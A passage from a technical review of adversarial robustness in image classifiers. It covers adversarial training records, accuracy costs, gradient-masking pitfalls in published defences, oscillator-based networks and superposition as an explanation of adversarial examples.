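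The human average is close to the predicted ceiling, which Bartoldson and colleagues regard as support for both figures. The match is suggestive, but it depends on which formula they fit and on the assumption about the 7,371 images. The invalid images are firmer evidence, because they show that on CIFAR-10, as on MNIST, an attacker can change what a picture shows while staying within the customary l_∞ limit. To score 100%, a network would have to label some images as objects that people can no longer see in them.

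The same thing can happen during training. The team found an example in which the ordinary ten-step attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". Networks may therefore learn some wrong labels from adversarial training, though the researchers did not measure how often. Removing such images from the test also has to be repeated for each network, because the perturbations depend on the network under attack. A more robust network forces the attacker to change more visible features, which may produce more invalid images.

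### The record since 2024

The next record needed no further training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from the idea that adversarial training weakens non-robust features without removing them. They tried to block what was left:

1. Freeze the weights of an adversarially trained network.
2. Run the training set through it once, and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel just before every activation function.
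3. From then on, replace any value within α standard deviations of the channel's mean with the mean itself, and leave the other values alone.
4. Try several values of α, and keep the one that gives the most robustness without noticeably reducing clean accuracy.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2. Values between 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.2, while a value of 0.45 is unchanged. The method assumes that common values carry little information, so replacing them with the mean should do the network little harm while removing variation that an attacker could exploit.

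Applying MeanSparse to Bartoldson's network raised its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. MeanSparse also set records on CIFAR-100, raising robust accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, and on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 62.12% at 4/255.

These gains need more scrutiny than gains from more data or larger models. Because the gradient is zero inside the flattened range, Amini and colleagues add the step only after training. Thresholds with the same property masked gradients on MNIST. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which offers some protection against a false result, but the stand-in gradients that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 would be a more demanding test.

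The table shows how the CIFAR-10 record has moved under AutoAttack.

| Year | Work | Additional training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | None | 53.1% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | None | 57.2% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Web pictures | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | Generated | 70.7% |
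| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | Generated | 73.7% |
| 2024 | Amini and colleagues | Generated | 75.3% |

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still listed MeanSparse networks as the most robust in all four of RobustBench's norm-bounded rankings, and the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The lack of newer models fits the predicted slowdown, but it could equally reflect the cost of training or researchers' shift to other problems.

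### The cost in clean accuracy

Developers usually report a robust network's clean accuracy without saying what the same network would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives their average shortfall in clean accuracy against ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The last column includes only models whose exact architecture had a published accuracy with ordinary training.

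| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean shortfall, all matches | Mean shortfall, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, l_∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |

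Of the 184 matched models, 94 had only an approximate match. For example, the benchmark compares a 70-layer Wide ResNet with a 40-layer one of half the width. The approximation matters most on CIFAR-100, where excluding these models reduces the shortfall by 3.5 points.

The averages also include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate how much clean accuracy the best current methods lose. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks under l_∞ attack average 93.7% clean accuracy, while an ordinary Wide ResNet, a design many robust models use, reaches about 96%. But some robust networks were trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, which makes the loss look smaller than it is.

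The ten most robust networks are less accurate than the best ordinary classifier of any design, by about 6 points on CIFAR-10 in either norm, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100. Part of that gap comes from architecture and training data rather than adversarial training, but the whole gap still matters to a company choosing between a robust model and the most accurate one available.

Theory suggests that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, but much of the loss in early networks was avoidable. Gowal and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by adding images from outside the dataset. Bartoldson's network beats Mądry's by about 6 points on clean images and by nearly 30 under AutoAttack. Scarce data and small networks must therefore have caused much of the early loss, though the remaining gap on CIFAR-100 is large enough that more data and larger networks may not close it.

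### ImageNet and very large datasets

The best robust accuracy on ImageNet, 62.12%, comes from a MeanSparse version of a large transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy. It is not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 record, because the ImageNet test allows each pixel value to change only half as much. Larger models generally do better on ImageNet too, but Bartoldson's formula predicts a ceiling only for CIFAR-10.

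Many developers now use large pretrained models that have had no adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether scale alone makes such models harder to fool. Their 36 models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted objects, image corruption and changes of artistic style. None used the model's gradients or was restricted by a norm bound.

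Taken separately, ten times as much data went with a drop of 3.2 points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. But larger models had usually also seen more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they found

success rate (%) ≈ 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters).

A tenfold increase in data then lowers the success rate by only half a point. The finding that data and model size matter about equally on CIFAR-10 came from a different setting, which may explain the apparent conflict. Bartoldson and colleagues added good images of CIFAR-10's ten classes and attacked each one during training. The web collections in the 2025 comparison vary widely in quality, and most of the models never trained on attacked images. The most robust model in that comparison, from the DINOv2 family, trained on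 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

The comparison is weak evidence about cause, because the 36 models also differ in architecture and training method. It is even weaker evidence about worst-case robustness, because a fixed pattern or a random colour shift is far weaker than an attack that searches for the most damaging change.

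In one of the paper's smaller experiments, Zimmerli and colleagues trained three networks on images covered with geometric patterns. The networks learned to cope with new shapes, sizes and rotations of the pattern, but not with new colours. Six people who labelled images covered with one of the hardest patterns stayed above 93% accuracy, even when the pattern was at its most opaque.

### Cheaper attacks and better use of generators

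If a hundredfold increase in computation adds four points, a more efficient training method could be more useful than more computation. The obvious way to save computation is to replace the ten attack steps with one, but single-step training can fail suddenly. Partway through training, the network loses nearly all its resistance to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, differs from the slower decline that Rice and colleagues described.

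Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights, the network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the network lost about 70% of its robustness. Ordinary training therefore does almost nothing to pull the weights back.

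Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. This works only if the average stays robust, so Pan combined the reset with a loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. On CIFAR-100, a small network reached 27.15% under AutoAttack, slightly better than standard multi-step training, with about half the computation. That saving is small next to the factor of 700 million that separates current networks from the estimate for human-level accuracy.

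A second approach gets more out of the diffusion model. Wang's recipe uses only its finished images, but a diffusion model also computes internal features as it removes noise. Huang and colleagues found that a simple classifier built on those features resists small perturbations better than an ordinary network, although it still falls well short of an adversarially trained one. They therefore used the features as an extra guide during adversarial training:

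1. Attack a training image with PGD as usual, and record the classifier's internal features for the attacked version.
2. Add a little noise to the unattacked image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and record the features from its middle layers.
3. Use a small extra network to translate the classifier's features into the form used by the diffusion model.
4. Add a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the two sets of features.

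The developer discards the diffusion model and the extra network after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before. Huang and colleagues report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the guide was the same diffusion model that had produced the training images, and the experiments used up to 50 million of them. Since the guide still improved accuracy, even that many images had evidently not captured everything useful the diffusion model had learned.

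## From 2020: Networks designed to resist attack without training on it

More data and larger networks bring diminishing returns, so some researchers have tried to build robustness into a network's structure or learning objective instead. Such a network would not need to train on attacks, and its protection might not be limited to one norm. But most of these designs have done well in their developers' tests and badly in later ones, so the strength of the evidence for each depends heavily on who attacked it and how.

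### Thirteen more broken defences

By 2020, developers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences to cover a wide range of ideas, and broke all thirteen with existing techniques. Most of the defences added no robustness. Developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Athalye and colleagues had warned against a similar shortcut in 2018, saying that if a developer changes a defence after testing it, the attacker has to take the new version into account.

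Xiao and colleagues (2020), whose defense was one of the thirteen, hid the gradients on purpose. They replaced the usual activation function with one that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are largest, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another, and the gradient describes only the current stretch. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in l_∞, they reported 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found the overall slope by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%, respectively. The design had therefore made adversarial training ineffective, probably because it also weakened the attack used during training.

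No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by giving AI agents the paper and code for a defence and asking for working adversarial examples. The best agent broke 21% of 51 real implementations. Another broke 75% of 24 simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. These figures date from March 2025 and AI agents have improved greatly since, so Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion may no longer hold. Published defences are also hard to check, since Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of 211 papers with public code. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.

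*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences that adaptive attacks then break.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

An evaluator looks for results that a properly working attack would not produce. The first two signs below were on Athalye's 2018 list, and the examples come from the case studies by Tramèr and colleagues and from later papers.

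- A black-box attack beats a gradient attack that has full access to the network. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this pattern for a learned image compressor placed in front of a classifier. The system did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks.
- Enormous perturbations fail to bring accuracy down to zero. At ε = 0.5 in l_∞, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, yet an ensemble based on error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40%. Tramèr and colleagues removed some numerically unstable operations from its output, improved the attack, and cut its accuracy at the usual limit from 57% to under 5%.
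- A change that should make no difference helps the attack. For one defence, dividing all the scores by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. An attack designed for that defence then lowered it to under 0.5%.
- The loss jumps up and down during the attack, as it did with the k-largest activation function.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attacker adds steps or restarts, which means that the original attack stopped too early.
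- The result is too good to be plausible. One defence claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although 25 are enough to make people change their answer.

An attack can also fail because of its loss function. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative gradient attack left a ResNet-20 network with 16% accuracy even when the perturbation limit allowed any image. The paper attributes this to the cross-entropy loss, which AutoAttack's designers had also found unreliable.

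The absence of warning signs doesn't show how robust a network is, either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks differed substantially in robust accuracy, even though their loss rose in much the same way and their gradients were about equally consistent from step to step. A smooth loss helps an attack make progress but doesn't indicate how often the attack will succeed.

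### The visual cortex and generative models

People resist small perturbations far better than networks do, so Dapello and colleagues (2020) copied the early stages of biological vision. They put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex at the front of standard ImageNet classifiers. The model filters the image for edges of particular widths and orientations, then adds random noise like that of real neurons. This design treats a network's learned early layers as a cause of its fragility. They tested the classifiers on full-size photographs, which is unusual for work of this kind. Without adversarial training, the classifiers resisted very small perturbations better than the originals did.

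Generative classifiers change the learning objective instead. They learn what images of each class look like and pick the class under which the input is most likely, whereas an ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the classes. This might make them less sensitive to faint patterns that separate the classes well but account for little of the image. Schott's MNIST model was an early example.

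Tramèr and colleagues attacked a more complex design that another team published in 2019. It combined three networks, random sampling, four scores for each class and a detector for suspicious inputs. They found that only one of the four scores differed much between classes. They used PGD to attack that score alone, averaging the randomness over 100 samples, and reduced accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

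The CIFAR-10 version had an even simpler weakness, because its generative part worked on features from an ordinary pretrained network. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed each image until these features matched those of an image from another class. Everything after the pretrained network then received almost the same input as for a genuine image of that class, and the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

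This result is only weak evidence against generative classifiers in general, because the CIFAR-10 version still depended on an ordinary, fragile network. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) say that generative classifiers are robust but take a lot of compute to train.

### An ensemble of resolutions and layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) argue that networks are vulnerable to attack because of how they learn to see. People see an object in a stream of views with different angles, distances and amounts of blur, as their eyes and surroundings move. A network learns from still, sharp images, each with one label. The two ways of learning lead to the same answers on most images, but an attacker can search for the exceptions.

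Their defence imitates the stream of views and also uses predictions from inside the network:

1. Make four versions of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. Add noise, shift each version by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
2. Enlarge the versions to the same size and stack them as one input with 12 colour channels instead of three.
3. Train a network on these stacks, starting from one already trained on ImageNet.
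4. Train a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer.
5. Combine the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The fourth step uses a pattern Fort and Lakshminarayanan found in ordinary networks. When an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, classifiers attached to most earlier layers still label it a dog.

CrossMax stops a few fooled layers from outvoting the rest. Suppose that three layers give "cat" scores of 4, 3 and 0, and "dog" scores of 1, 2 and 12. The third layer has been fooled, and a plain average favours "dog" by 5 to 2.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves 0, 0 and −12 for "cat" and −3, −1 and 0 for "dog". It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is 0 for both here. Finally, it takes the median for each class, and "cat" wins by 0 to −1. (For layers of a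 single network, the developers used the third-highest value instead of the median.)

Without adversarial training, a combination of three such networks scored 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The records at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%. With light adversarial training, the scores rose to 78.1% and 51.3%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so chance could shift the 71.9% by about 8 points either way.

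Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their networks often produced recognisable features of the wrong class instead of noise. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will be robust.

### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defense. The loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random numbers fixed.

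They also tested the original attack by replacing the network's last layer with one built so that every image has an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the original attack found only 60%.

In their own attack, they first targeted a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows how accuracy on 100 test images per dataset fell as they added known techniques to the attack.

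| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original tests | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

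These networks came from the developers' public code. The larger combinations behind the 71.9% and 78.1% results were not public, so nobody has tested them in the same way. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version. So some robustness remains, but much less than the original tests suggested.

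The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, but Fort discovered that its attack had broken the norm bound. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, and the table gives the corrected results. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

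Fort also found that some successful attacks within the limit changed what people saw. At a lecture, the audience chose the same labels as the network for two attacked pictures, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. The test was informal, with only those two images and a short list of possible answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also say that some of their perturbations look meaningful, while others do not.

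The re-evaluation is strong evidence against the proposed link between meaningful-looking attacks and robustness. Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that make sense to people. This design was meant to produce such gradients and did, but it raised robustness only slightly.

### Networks of coupled oscillators

Miyato and colleagues replaced ordinary neurons with oscillators, which influence one another over several time steps. Each oscillator is an arrow of length 1 in N dimensions, so with N = 2 it is a direction on a circle. At every step, oscillator i changes according to

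xᵢ ← Π( xᵢ + γ · [ Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj( cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ ) ] ).

Ωᵢ rotates the arrow at its own rate, cᵢ is the influence of the image, and Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i. Proj keeps only the part of the pull at right angles to the arrow, γ is the step size, and Π resets the arrow's length to 1. Training sets the rotations and the couplings. The next layer uses the arrows' directions relative to one another.

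With N = 2 and the simplest kind of coupling, each oscillator pulls on its neighbour in proportion to the sine of the angle between them. This is the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to study how oscillators synchronize. Suppose two oscillators point 60° apart, with a coupling of 0.5, a step size of 1 and no other influences. In one step, each turns about 23° towards the other, so the angle between them shrinks to about 13°.

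Habibi and colleagues suggest that this pull could protect the network, because if a perturbation turns a few oscillators the wrong way, their neighbours can pull them back. This argument is weaker for l_∞ attacks, which can change every pixel and push many neighbouring oscillators in the same direction.

Miyato and colleagues trained their networks on clean CIFAR-10 images. A version with N = 2 had 84.6% clean accuracy and 64.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with gradients averaged over random runs. An ordinary network trained on noisy images had similar clean accuracy but 25.5% robust accuracy.

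The robustness depends on details that seem minor. When Miyato and colleagues removed the Proj step, clean accuracy rose to 89.9%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. They also observed that the oscillators were noisy at N = 2, which could make gradients harder to follow. The earlier *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) openly relied on this kind of effect, attributing the robustness of its oscillation-inspired neurons to gradients so steep that they became unstable. Because the two designs differ, this doesn't show that the newer one also masks gradients, but it is a reason to test it carefully.

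### Adding predictive pretraining

In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues combined the oscillators with a different learning objective and called the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning. Training has two stages:

1. Show the network altered versions of the same unlabelled image, and train it to predict the features of one version from those of another. Alongside it, keep a slowly changing copy whose weights are a running average of the network's weights.
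2. Take the slow copy, add a classification layer, and train it on labelled images in the ordinary way.

Each stage lasts 400 passes through the data. The table shows what the oscillators and the pretraining contribute on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the randomised form of AutoAttack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.2% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.0% | 0.2% |
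| Oscillators | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The pretraining does not improve an ordinary network's score, but it raises the oscillators' score by almost 12 points. With SimSiam, a related pretraining method, the oscillators scored 74.8%. With BYOL, another related method, they scored 46.2%, well below their score without pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the full design scored 50.4%.

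This network took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train on a single graphics processor, 358 times fewer than Bartoldson's adversarially trained network, and its clean accuracy is about 7 points lower.

The 76.63% cannot be ranked against the 75.28% record on RobustBench, because the oscillators start in random directions each time the network runs and RobustBench excludes randomised networks. The randomised form of AutoAttack uses only two gradient attacks, averaging each gradient over 20 runs. It has badly overestimated the robustness of other defences, including the multi-resolution ensemble and DiffPure.

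### Signs of masking in the oscillator network

Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for masking, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.1% |
| AutoAttack, randomised form | 76.6% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 81.8% |
| PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, then transferred | 70.6% |

More steps make PGD stronger, and gradient attacks beat Square Attack, both of which are reassuring. But the most successful attack was transferred from a different network, which is one of the clearest warning signs of gradient masking. Transferred attacks are usually weak, and Tramèr and colleagues found that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. The same problem appears in l_2 at ε = 0.5, where accuracy was 82.1% under PGD and 78.5% under the transferred attack.

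Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that 76.63% is not a worst-case figure and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. Their transfer result already shows that the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.6%, since any attacker could use the same images.

The transfer results also cast doubt on part of the gain from pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy by 11.7 points under AutoAttack but by only 3.5 points under the transferred attack, from 67.1% to 70.6%. Without pretraining, the oscillators did slightly worse under AutoAttack than under the transferred attack, as expected. Pretraining may therefore have both made the network more robust and made its gradients less useful to an attacker.

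Randomness is probably not the main source of the score, because a version with fixed starting directions still had 85.3% clean accuracy and 76.8% robust accuracy. Habibi and colleagues report only their main test's score for this version, but it could also be tested with RobustBench's four standard attacks. Another useful test would be to attack a copy with smoother dynamics, since a similar substitution exposed the weakness of the multi-resolution ensemble. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent attack on the design.

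### The collapse at four dimensions

The robustness almost disappears when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. The table shows networks with the same amount of training.

| Oscillator dimension N | Time steps per layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 5 | 65.4% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 92.1% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 5 | 92.1% | 0.02% |

Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that a perturbation can't turn them independently. Four dimensions may give them enough freedom to carry the perturbation and still agree. If so, the coupling makes the network robust, and weakening it would remove that robustness, as the second condition for a cause requires. But masking could also explain the result. If the noisy motion at N = 2 hides the gradients, smoother motion at N = 4 would also make the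 network easy to attack.

Results can also vary greatly for no obvious reason. Two networks with the same listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.9% and 30.1%, although the main configuration was stable over five training runs. Habibi and colleagues have no theory that predicts which configurations will be robust, and they do not claim that their design removes a specific flaw in ordinary networks. They describe the oscillators and the pretraining as biases towards consistent, stable features.

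Some evidence suggests that the benefit extends beyond l_∞ attacks. The pretrained network did better than the oscillators alone on all 15 kinds of ordinary image damage in a standard test, including blur, fog and compression, and average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.6%. This damage is not chosen to fool the network, so the test gives little evidence about robustness to rotations, l_1 attacks or other deliberate changes.

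All the robustness tests used 32-by-32-pixel images. Miyato and colleagues trained an oscillator network on ImageNet, but they used it to find objects in photographs and did not report how it performed under attack. Habibi and colleagues say that testing their method on ImageNet would require building oscillators into architectures that already work well on larger images.

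## From 2022: Explanations from inside the network

The work on oscillator networks did not explain why ordinary networks are fragile. Researchers have recently proposed two hypotheses based on measurements of ordinary networks. The first is that a network stores more features than it has room for, and an attacker exploits the overlaps between them. The second is that each class takes up so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to every class. Designers could in principle change either of these properties, so researchers can test the hypotheses by doing so.

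### More features than dimensions

A layer with 512 neurons turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inside of networks often find that a recognisable property, such as a curve or a floppy ear, corresponds to a direction in this space. They call these properties features. A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a network stores more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

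In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks do this when features are rare. Their model compresses a list x of n feature strengths into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The list b contains an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the training data, each feature is absent with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1.

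If all features are equally important and only feature i is present, at full strength, the model's error is

(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first part is smallest when the model gives feature i a direction of its own with length 1. The second part is interference, the false signal that feature i causes in the others. ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless, and a slightly negative offset cancels small positive ones. Interference therefore does most of its damage when several features appear at once, which rarely happens if S is high.

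The best way to store features depends on their sparsity, S. Elhage and colleagues gave a model five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31.

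### How an attacker uses the overlap

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Features 1 and 2 don't overlap, but feature 3 overlaps with each of them by 0.71. The network reads a feature's strength by projecting the stored point onto that feature's direction, and it outputs the feature with the highest reading.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
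|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Readings | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| True strengths after the attack | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Readings after the attack | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.03 |

When the attacker raises feature 2 by 0.15, the network outputs "feature 3", which is not in the input. With three dimensions, the readings would equal the true strengths, and feature 1 would still have the highest reading by a wide margin.

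A real layer may store thousands of features, so the overlaps can be much smaller. Say that 400 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.005 takes a perturbation of l_2 size √400 × 0.005 = 0.1, measured in feature strengths, and moves the target's reading by

400 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.2.

That is twice the effect of applying the whole perturbation to the target itself. As in Goodfellow's linear argument, random signs would have far less effect, typically moving the reading by only 0.01. The negative offsets that the network learns in training are large enough to absorb such accidental interference, but not interference that an attacker has coordinated. Superposition extends the linear argument by explaining why a network responds to so many irrelevant directions.

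In the toy model, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, vulnerability to perturbations a tenth the size of the average input more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and thought it very unclear how much of their toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

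### Changing superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Using the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they changed the amount of superposition to test its effect on robustness, then changed robustness to test its effect on superposition.

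Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity. Sparser data led the models to store more features per dimension, and those models were easier to fool. With Elhage's attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose overall, but it dipped where the models stored features in pairs with opposite directions.

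Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which the models are tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparser inputs activate fewer neurons and give an attacker fewer gradients to follow. Their other intervention, which avoids this problem, was to train new models on the same data with an even mix of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models at the same sparsity. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

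The amount of superposition does not fully explain robustness, even in the toy model. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Adversarial training could reduce superposition by rearranging features or by dropping some. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeats the toy experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions and counts how many features each model stores. At four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained models dropped more features than the ordinary ones. The features they kept tended to point in nearly opposite directions, which interfere least.

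Another experiment used 100 features labeled in advance as robust or non-robust, a distinction from Ilyas and colleagues. The 30 robust features had strengths of up to 6.0, and the other 70 had strengths of at most 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The difference in strength between robust and non-robust features may be enough to produce this perfect match. The attack can change each input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, which is roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data and several times the full strength of a non-robust feature. An attacker can therefore erase any of the 70 non-robust features completely, or fake it at many times its natural strength. Dropping these features also adds little to the model's error, which is the squared difference between the original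 and recovered strengths. Leaving out a feature at full strength adds 36 to the error if it is robust and 0.04 if it is non-robust. Training with random noise of a similar size might produce the same result, but the experiment has no such control.

The toy model also has no labels, so its non-robust features can't help predict labels the way those in photographs do. The paper calls the toy features a necessary approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by dropping weak features. To test whether robustness matters separately from strength, researchers would need features of equal strength that differ in how easily an attacker can change them.

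### Measuring superposition in real networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions. It uses only a few directions for each image. If the layer stores many overlapping features, a few directions should rebuild its activations badly.

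Gorton and Lewis applied this to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one trained normally and the others adversarially, with l_2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries per image, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the robust networks have less superposition, and could not think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network ignores fine detail, so its activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

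They also counted the dictionary entries that attacked images activate. In the network's final stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if the attack works through many overlapping features. FGSM, a one-step attack, raised it only to 128. Since one-step attacks also fool undefended networks, an attack can succeed without a large increase in active features.

Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, so in the ImageNet experiment they changed robustness and then examined superposition. The experiment therefore cannot show that less superposition would make a real network more robust.

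Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also begin with a sparse autoencoder, but they estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activation in the dictionary, the effective number is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ.

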